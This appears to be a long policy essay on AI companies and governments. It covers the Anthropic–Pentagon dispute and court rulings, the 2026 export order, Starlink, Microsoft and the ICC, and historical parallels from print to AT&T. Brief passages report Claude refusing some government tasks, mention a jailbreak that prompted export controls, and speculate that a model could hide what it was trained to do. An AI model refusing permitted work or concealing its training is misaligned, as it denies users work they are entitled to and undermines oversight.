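American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This account of the dispute between Anthropic and the government comes mainly from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. The government did not dispute most of these facts.

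Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

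In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those against using Claude to control weapons or surveil Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, so much surveillance might be lawful only because nobody had been able to carry it out before.

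The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees, not suppliers, decide how the military fights. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. His under secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operations. But if Michael's account is right, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a software company during an attack.

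The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after a January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports, the company then raised concerns with Palantir about how the military had used Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

### The ultimatum

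Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous to national security and essential to it.

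The Pentagon and Anthropic both had alternatives. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to one of them. The threat to stop buying Claude was weak because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a small sum for Anthropic. The threat to Anthropic's other business was much stronger. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be 30 times the agreement's maximum annual value.

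Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

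Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. Michael emailed Amodei that day about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The laws resemble each other, but small differences in wording turned out to matter:

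| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 for defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
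| Was Anthropic a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation said that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. It also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. By April it was also discussing joint work on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and Lin thought it would be unlikely to do that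 with a company it suspected of sabotage.

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic and said it was free to choose its supplier. The Justice Department had already narrowed the boycott in court. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the department's concessions, including that military contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon.

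In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted the Pentagon's main argument. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and Claude had sometimes refused tasks from government users. The dispute about an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported regulating AI.

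The majority thought Anthropic could be a risk without having a bad motive. It read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow something. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point that Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, the majority said that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that the military will need new versions, each of which Anthropic trains.

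Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

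Henderson identifies the main problem with the majority's reading. Every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on that reading the secretary could probably designate any of them, and a company's safety would depend on staying on good terms with him. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers. The majority was right that a military has good reason to avoid a model that may refuse an order during a battle, but the military could buy a different model without declaring the first supplier a threat to national security.

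The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law. But the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is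 Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Seven months to replace Claude

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took much longer because Claude was part of systems it used in combat.

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The military therefore seems to have started the war using a model that its own leaders had just called a danger to the country. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role,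 if any, Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to finish moving its classified work by then. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24. The report came about a month after the deadline and seven months after Trump's order.

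These seven months show both the extent and the limits of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. Anthropic could not shut down installed copies of Claude, and it had offered to help with the transition. A supplier able and willing to switch off its service remotely would have had far more power over the Pentagon in the first week of the war.

Neither side gave way on the original demand, so Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon got other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced its own deal just as the government was cutting ties with Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but the company could still file to sell shares to the public in October. The government never used the Defense Production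 Act, so the dispute does not settle whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, while the first dispute was still in court, the government used a different power against Anthropic, applying export controls to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company immediately took the models offline and kept them offline until 30 June.

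The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. According to *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Online services usually don't know their customers' nationality, which is probably why the ban also cut off Americans.

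The post says this was the first time a government had applied export controls to an AI model. It says the controls were prompted by a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and repeats Anthropic's claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, the controls did little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could have used GPT-5.5 instead. However, the post is clearly sympathetic to Anthropic, and officials may have had undisclosed information about the models.

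Anthropic had no good alternative to complying with the export order. It could find other customers to replace the Pentagon, but it could not choose which government regulated its exports. Moving abroad would have taken far longer than 18 days, and breaking export law can be a crime. The company had months to argue the contract dispute in court, but the export order took its best products off the market before any judge could consider it.

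Foreign customers lost access though they had no part in the dispute. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* argues that the shutdown makes it easier for other countries to justify paying for AI that Washington cannot switch off. It cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI can cost 10–30% more. Suppose a foreign tax office spends $10 million a year on an American model, and losing it suddenly would cost $20 million in delays and emergency work. Local AI would cost an extra $1–3 million a year, so it would be worth buying if the annual chance of a shutdown were above 5–15%. Before June 2026, many officials would have put the chance well below that.

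Open-weight models may be cheaper insurance. Many of the best are Chinese, so an American order meant to protect national security could help China's AI companies.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine depended on Starlink in much more urgent circumstances, because it was at war and had no substitute.

In September 2022, after Ukraine had sent explosive boats towards the Russian fleet near Crimea, Musk refused to turn on Starlink there, saying that SpaceX would otherwise be complicit in a major act of war. The attack failed. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage during the attack, but later corrected this. The correction matters for judging Musk, but in either case a private citizen of another country had decided where Ukraine's weapons could operate.

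Musk may have gone further later that month. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, including around Kherson, and that some troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

SpaceX also used its position to ask the Pentagon for money. In September 2022 it said that it could not go on paying for Ukraine's Starlink service, which would cost almost $400 million over the next year. Musk withdrew the request after it became public, but the Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023. According to the New York Times, the Pentagon also bought several hundred terminals and controlled where in Ukraine they worked. So the American government could get by contract some of the control that Musk had denied Ukraine.

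Starlink could also give Washington power over Ukraine. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the service if Ukraine did not sign a deal on its minerals. Musk denied this. Poland pays for part of the service. When its foreign minister suggested in March that Poland might need another supplier, Musk replied that "there is no substitute for Starlink".

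### Microsoft, the International Criminal Court and an Israeli unit

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

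The US government held most of the power here, although people often cite the case as an example of a technology company's power over a public institution. American companies that serve a person under sanctions risk heavy penalties, and Microsoft had no dispute of its own with Khan. The court's only option was to look for another supplier, because it could not punish Microsoft or lift the sanctions. In October 2025 it said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed with the German government's support.

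Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in 2025 the company applied them to Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft, which had already faced protests by its employees, ordered a review that found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it said it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

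The unit had apparently moved the recordings within days of the first report, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could keep the recordings off its own servers, but it probably did not stop the surveillance. Neither side lost much, because Microsoft kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and the unit could find another supplier.

### What decided who gave way

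| Dispute | Whose government? | Could the customer switch? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | A foreign one | No | Ukraine went without coverage |
| Sanctions on the ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Microsoft's own, acting against a foreign customer | Yes, but slowly | Khan lost his email account and the court began to leave Microsoft |
| Unit 8200's recordings, 2025 | A foreign one | Yes, apparently within days | The unit moved its data |
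| Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, 2026 | Anthropic's own | Yes, in about seven months | Anthropic kept its terms and the Pentagon changed supplier |
| Export order, 2026 | Anthropic's own | Not relevant, because the government was not acting as a customer | Anthropic complied |

A company's home government had the most influence when it acted as a lawmaker rather than a customer. Sanctions and export controls made Microsoft and Anthropic act almost immediately. As a customer, the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere but could not get Anthropic to change its terms, even when it threatened the company's other sales. Foreign governments could act only as customers, and their bargaining power depended on finding a substitute, so Israel, which could find one, had more than Ukraine, which could not.

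A company's power over a government also depends on where its technology runs. SpaceX can change Starlink's coverage from its own computers, whereas Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on classified networks. A government that runs a model itself has time to find a replacement if the company cuts it off, though it gets no updates in the meantime. Most agencies use commercial AI over the internet, so they have less protection than the Pentagon had.

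These five cases may give a misleading picture, because disputes tend to become public only when neither side gives way early. If most companies quietly accept a government's terms, the public record will mainly contain the few that refused, and companies will look more defiant than they are. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some of them may have agreed with the Pentagon, but others may decide not to object after what happened to Anthropic. Officials can also give way privately, dropping a demand because they expect a supplier they depend on to refuse it. Researchers could look for both kinds of concession by comparing the first drafts of AI contracts with the signed versions.

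### Disputes over much stronger models

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because several other companies had models of about the same quality. If one company's model were far ahead, switching would mean fighting with worse AI than an enemy might have. The company could then demand much more, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to use compulsory powers or nationalise it. Hegseth made contradictory threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it under the Defense Production Act. He chose exclusion, but he would probably choose the Act if the supplier were irreplaceable. If the company's lead were large enough, as in Cotra's scenario, even compulsion might fail.

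A stronger model would also make a company's promises harder to trust. The government told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to reflect the company's own moral and political judgements, whatever it signed. Lin took this as a sign that accepting the clause would not have saved the company. There was little evidence for this fear in 2026, but it would be more reasonable if the model commanded drones or ran a ministry and could hide what it had been trained to do. To end a dispute, a company would then have to let the government inspect how it trained the model, as well as sign a contract.

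The appeals court's ruling could also create a difficulty for the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that government AI agents should refuse illegal orders. On the majority's reading, a company that trained its model to refuse such orders might be manipulating its product to deny the government a function, and its good intentions would be no defence. The Pentagon asks only for lawful uses, so in principle it should not object to such a model. But if the model refused an order that the secretary considered lawful, the secretary could designate the company a supply chain risk. Congress could prevent this by stating in the statute that refusing to break the law is not a supply chain risk, and by letting a court decide disputed cases.

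Courts may also be too slow. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and the two courts took about six months to rule. If AI greatly speeds up research, a model may no longer be in use by the time judges rule on it.

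## What earlier information technologies did to governments and firms

People who forecast what AI will do to governments often compare it with the printing press, the railway or the computer. Such a comparison is useful only if AI affects governments in the same way as the earlier technology. Similar importance isn't enough, because an important technology could strengthen a state or ruin it. Railways made it cheaper for officials in Washington to check on a distant customs house. If AI also makes distant staff cheaper to supervise, the history of the railway is evidence about AI, even if AI turns out to matter far more or far less.

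The table gives a rough comparison of the main cases.

| Technology | What became cheaper | Main early users | How long governments took to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Copying a text | Printers, churches, merchants and governments | A century or more |
| Railways and the telegraph | Travel and messages | Private companies, in the United States | Several decades |
| Punched cards | Sorting and counting records | The US census | Months to a few years |
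| Mainframe computers | Calculation | Armed forces, the census and large firms | One or two decades |
| The internet | Publishing and exchanging information | Researchers, then firms and the public | Most US agencies have gained little in three decades |

### Print and written records

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. Printing soon became a private business that served both governments and their critics. Printers across Germany reissued Martin Luther's attacks on the Catholic Church within months of 1517, and neither the pope nor the emperor could stop them.

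Governments used print to send the same law or question to many places. In 1577 the Spanish crown sent its officials in the Americas a printed list of 50 questions about their districts. The replies took years to arrive, and somebody had to read each one. Governments also gathered more information without print. In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every English parish to record its baptisms, marriages and burials, which the clergy could do by hand.

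England also recruited the printing industry to police itself. In 1557 the crown gave the Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, control of nearly all printing. The guild searched for illegal books, and had a commercial reason to do so because many illegal printers were competitors. The arrangement lasted, with interruptions, until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. A government today could make a similar bargain with a few AI companies, protecting their market position if they controlled what people did with their models.

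European states generally became stronger in the two centuries after Luther, though those who think AI will weaken governments can point to him, since people can copy an open-weight model much as printers copied his pamphlets. The states fought expensive wars and built tax administrations to pay for them, which probably mattered more than print did.

### Railways and the telegraph

Most early American railways had a single track, so trains running in opposite directions could collide. *The Control Revolution* (Beniger, 1986) describes how one railway responded by giving its conductors synchronised watches, precise timetables and standard instructions for delays. The telegraph then made it easier to coordinate trains over long distances. By 1852, eight years after Samuel Morse demonstrated it, the American network had about 23,000 miles of line. Beniger argues that most of the new information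 technology began in private firms, which needed it to control goods that steam power now moved faster.

Governments were slow to regulate these firms, as Caputo recounts in his history of American administrative law. In August 1871 a locomotive ran into a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. An investigation found that the railway company "had broken no existing law". Railways also charged some customers unfairly high rates, but no state could control rates beyond its borders. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first modern federal regulator. By 1890 the country had 166,000 miles of track, up from 9,000 in 1850.

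The ICC could examine companies' books and demand uniform reports. But in 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given the commission power to set rates, and Congress did not provide that power until 1906. This history is a strong example for the view that institutions limit what AI can change, because an AI system that could find every unfair rate in 1900 would not have given the ICC the legal authority to set fair ones.

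Caputo traces the conflict between expert government and public oversight back to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), and finds the same pattern in the 1930s and again with computers. He offers the pattern as only a partial explanation, acknowledging that politics also mattered, including decades of protest by farmers.

The railways also helped the federal government control its own staff. For much of the nineteenth century, officials in Washington could not easily supervise people in distant offices. Inspectors typically visited each local land office once a year, which left plenty of time for fraud. Department heads therefore hired people they trusted, often through friends and party connections.

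In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) tested whether faster travel changed this. They digitised 15,801 pages of federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905, leaving out the Post Office, and calculated the travel time from Washington to every county in each decade. Because a new railway could also attract officials by making a county richer, they compared counties that gained similar amounts of local track and similar access to markets but different reductions in travel time to Washington. Faster travel to other large cities made no difference, which suggests that the effect came from the connection to the capital.

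If travel times had not fallen, the share of counties with a federal presence in 1900 would have been an estimated 14.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter. The effect was stronger for tax collection and for jobs where misconduct was hard to detect. In better-connected counties, officials kept their jobs longer and were less likely to share a surname with a colleague, so the government seems to have relied less on family and party loyalty. Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024) reports similar results for the telegraph.

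Mastrorocco and Teso found that faster travel made Washington more likely to place officials with managerial duties in a county. This is probably the best historical evidence that easier monitoring strengthens a state. It also complicates the fear that AI will concentrate every decision at the top, because a ministry that can check a local office's decisions may let it make more of them. But Mastrorocco and Teso also note that easier communication could reduce delegation when headquarters can solve local problems itself, and AI might have that effect.

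Better organisation could improve government without new technology. The Pendleton Act of 1883 protected some federal officials from political interference. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) found that city post offices covered by the reform made fewer delivery errors and became more productive, especially in election years. Businesses and inventors may also have gained from a capable state. *State Capacity and American Technology* (Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson, 2016) found that patenting tended to surge in a county after post offices opened there.

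### Punched cards, the census and social insurance

By the late nineteenth century, governments needed more information about their growing populations than clerks could process. American clerks spent most of the 1880s working on the 1880 census. For the 1890 census, Herman Hollerith, a former census employee, supplied electric machines that counted holes punched in cards, and the Census Office announced the total population within months. The government adopted punched-card machines before most businesses did. Beniger mentions a contract, six years after the census, to process a year's records for Travelers' Insurance with Hollerith's system.

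The census director thought Hollerith charged too much, so in 1905 the bureau stopped using his machines and developed its own for the 1910 census. One of its engineers, James Powers, then founded a competing company. The government avoided depending on one firm because it could hire people to build a substitute and had several years before the next census. A ministry today could probably build its own replacement for an AI tool that sorts its post, but few governments could build a frontier model.

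Punched cards also made mass social insurance much easier to run. Caputo reports that the new American Social Security system used them to register 26 million workers in its first four months. But access to similar machines did not guarantee a similar result. In Britain, three schemes for centralised registers of information failed in the early twentieth century, according to Weller's (2005) review of *The Government Machine*.

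Social Security is a good precedent for expecting AI to strengthen governments, but punched cards also helped governments persecute people. In Times Higher Education's *A Big Brother's dream machine* (2004), the historian Paul Ceruzzi notes that the Nazis used the cards to help identify people to send to concentration camps. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army tabulations showing where Japanese Americans lived, which the army used to plan their internment. The information came from a census taken in a democracy before anyone planned to detain them.

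### Mainframes and expert regulation

In *The Government Machine*, which Weller and Ceruzzi reviewed, Agar argues that British officials worked like parts of a machine before they had many machines, and calls the computer the "apotheosis of the civil servant". An influential report of 1854 had divided their work into "intellectual" and "mechanical" labour. If Agar is right, computers spread through government partly because officials had spent a century making their work suitable for machines. An agency that has never standardised its work may benefit much less from the same technology, though AI needs less standardisation than a mainframe did.

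Computers also allowed governments to regulate harms that no inspector could see. In the 1970s American agencies used computer models to estimate how pollution spread and how likely a nuclear accident was. A model's results could determine what a factory could legally emit, although they depended on disputed assumptions. Caputo points out that an agency could file the model's data and settings for others to check, but few judges or legislators could understand them. In 1983 and 1984 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on uncertain scientific predictions and on reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

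In Caputo's account, American government by 1985 combined expert commissions, mass programmes based on statistics and regulation based on computer models. Each had added its own procedures without replacing the earlier ones. He bases his proposals for AI in government on this history.

Computers also changed the government's relationship with firms. In the last three decades of the twentieth century, Weller writes, the British government increasingly hired private companies to develop and maintain its systems, and came to depend on their expertise. This is a closer precedent for dependence on AI companies than most grander comparisons. Ministers kept their power, but a government that no longer employed people who understood its systems had difficulty judging what it was buying.

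### The internet

The share of Americans using the internet rose from less than 1% in 1990 to 93% by 2023, yet Caputo thinks the internet barely changed how American agencies work. People can now file forms and read public comments online, but the procedures behind the websites are mostly the same. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT), and the Government Accountability Office found that their IT projects too often fail or run over budget.

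Pahlka observes that American state capacity declined as the internet spread, but says that how much technology contributed is debatable. One reason to doubt that the internet was the main cause is that many of the procedures Caputo blames for slow government date from before 1985, when hardly anyone was online. The internet may still have made the government look worse, because people got used to much better service from private companies.

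Some companies also gained from the government's weakness. Caputo gives the example of tax software companies, which have lobbied against simpler filing. An AI company that sells help with government forms could have the same interest in keeping them complicated.

The internet is a better example of both Vaintrob's adoption gap and the sceptics' argument about institutions than any earlier case. The technology was cheap and nearly everyone could use it, yet most agencies changed little. But the internet mainly gave agencies a new way to receive and publish information. Staff still had to read the forms that arrived, so a department with too few caseworkers could still be short of them after putting its application online.

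### The East India Company, Western Union and AT&T

In 1765 the East India Company acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which helped pay for the army that eventually outgrew Britain's. Parliament imposed some controls in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan, and set up a board to supervise it in 1784. The Crown did not take over the Company's territory until 1858.

The East India Company's power came from advantages that no AI company has, though people who fear that AI companies could rival states like to cite it. It had an army, taxed millions of people and operated where a letter from London could take six months to arrive. Many members of Parliament also owned its shares. The American government can reach an AI company in California much more easily. Officials may still find it hard to examine the company's unreleased models, which could delay them much as distance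 delayed officials in London.

People outside the United States have more reason to take the comparison with the East India Company seriously. When the British state took over the Company's rule, the people of Bengal came under a foreign government after nearly a century under a foreign company. Similarly, if the US government gained full control of AI companies, people in countries that relied on their models would still depend on a government they could not vote out.

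The American telegraph and telephone companies are better precedents for relations between a company and its own government. Congress paid for Morse's first line between Washington and Baltimore but declined to buy his patent, and private companies built most of the network. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two main rivals. Some historians think it secretly helped Rutherford Hayes in the disputed presidential election of 1876 by letting his allies read Democrats' telegrams. Britain nationalised its telegraphs in 1870, but Congress did not give the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over telegraph and telephone rates until 1910.

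AT&T, which dominated the telephone business, often found regulation useful. In 1913 it agreed to sell its stake in Western Union and connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. In return, the government dropped the threat of an antitrust case. The government took control of the telephone network in 1918, during the First World War, but left AT&T's managers in charge, allowed higher rates, and returned the network a year later. AT&T then remained a regulated monopoly until 1984, when it was broken up as a result of a lawsuit the government had filed in 1974.

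This history supports the view that governments keep control over companies on their own territory, but that control did not always serve the public well. The government could seize AT&T's network in weeks, but it needed the company's staff to run it. Regulation also protected AT&T from competition for decades.

The most useful precedent for AI may be a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license its existing patents to other American firms, mostly without charge, and to stay out of businesses such as selling computers. The government thus limited the company's power without owning it. Cotra's proposal that AI companies sell access to their best internal models has a similar purpose. But AT&T's competitors could read the patents and use the inventions themselves, whereas an AI company selling access could keep control of the model and the computers that run it.

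### When the tool can read

Earlier information technologies stored and moved information, or counted and calculated with it, while people still had to interpret most of it. A telegram reached Washington in minutes, but a clerk had to work out what it meant. AI can do some of this interpretation, which is the strongest reason to doubt that its effects will resemble those of earlier tools.

Suppose a ministry has 25 officials who each work 40 hours a week and need an hour to read a report, so together they can read 1,000 reports a week. If a new network makes reports so cheap to send that 10,000 arrive each week, the ministry must hire another 225 officials or ignore 90% of the reports. If AI reads them all and passes on the 5% that need a person's judgement, 13 officials can read those. Somebody would still have to check whether the AI had set aside the wrong ones.

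The US federal government added an average of 235 jobs a year between 1817 and 1859, and more than 3,000 a year in the 1880s, according to Kellogg Insight. The Civil War and westward expansion explain some of the increase, but better communications also gave Washington more offices to supervise. States that gained capacity therefore usually gained officials, some of whom could refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it, whereas AI could increase capacity without adding those people.

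Earlier governments also had to simplify information before they could use it. Beniger describes rationalisation, the replacement of personal judgement with standard categories and rules, as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". A punched card had room for a person's age and occupation but not for an explanation of why she had lost her job. AI can read such an explanation, which could make government less crude, but officials could also take details they once had to ignore and use them against people.

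Computers were already deciding Dutch student grants in the 1980s, once officials had turned the law into fixed rules. AI extends automated decisions to cases that nobody has reduced to rules. It also gives the supplier a new kind of influence. Western Union could delay or leak a message, but it did not interpret the message for the recipient. A company whose model summarises a minister's papers could affect the minister's decisions through how it trained the model, even if it did not intend to.

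### Which cases people remember

Historical comparisons tend to favour technologies that people already consider important, such as the printing press and the railway. Someone who studies only these will expect too much from the next invention. Few researchers ask what the fax machine did to state capacity, probably because it did little, and many other technologies that once impressed officials may also have had little effect.

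Much of the evidence also comes from the United States. Shalizi, reviewing *The Control Revolution*, complains that Beniger covers almost no other country and says little about the military. China had a very different experience with the telegraph. Thompson (2015) describes in *The Wire* how the Qing government built a strategic network from 1881, partly through a privately owned telegraph administration, and then faced a communications crisis during the Boxer Uprising of 1900. The dynasty fell in 1912. The Economic History Society's *Wiring China* reports that the telegraph lowered prices in places hit by floods or drought, but also strengthened the traders who already dominated commerce.

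The fall of the Qing shows that a government can adopt a powerful information technology and still collapse within a few decades. It does not show that the telegraph weakened the state, because the Qing had many other problems. Few careful studies examine how modern information technology affects state capacity. *Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025), which examines disaster relief under the Qing, calls this effect "relatively underresearched".

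### Less time to adapt

American railway mileage grew about eighteenfold between 1850 and 1890, doubling roughly every nine and a half years. If the use of AI doubled every year, the same growth would take just over four years. Congress took 19 years after creating the Interstate Commerce Commission to give it clear power over railway rates, and an AI regulator that waited that long for its powers would probably be useless. Pahlka considers even the four-year average she cites for federal consultation far too slow, because she thinks an AI system is out of date after four months.

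Governments have sometimes moved much faster. Social Security registered most of the workers it covered within months, and the government began its wartime takeover of the telephone network about two weeks after Congress authorised it. In both cases the government was using powers that Congress had just given it. Deciding what a company might charge, which records it had to open or when a monopoly should end took far longer, because these questions divided powerful groups and ended up in court. If AI develops as quickly as some forecasters expect, governments may find it easier to use AI, or to seize it, than to agree on rules for it.
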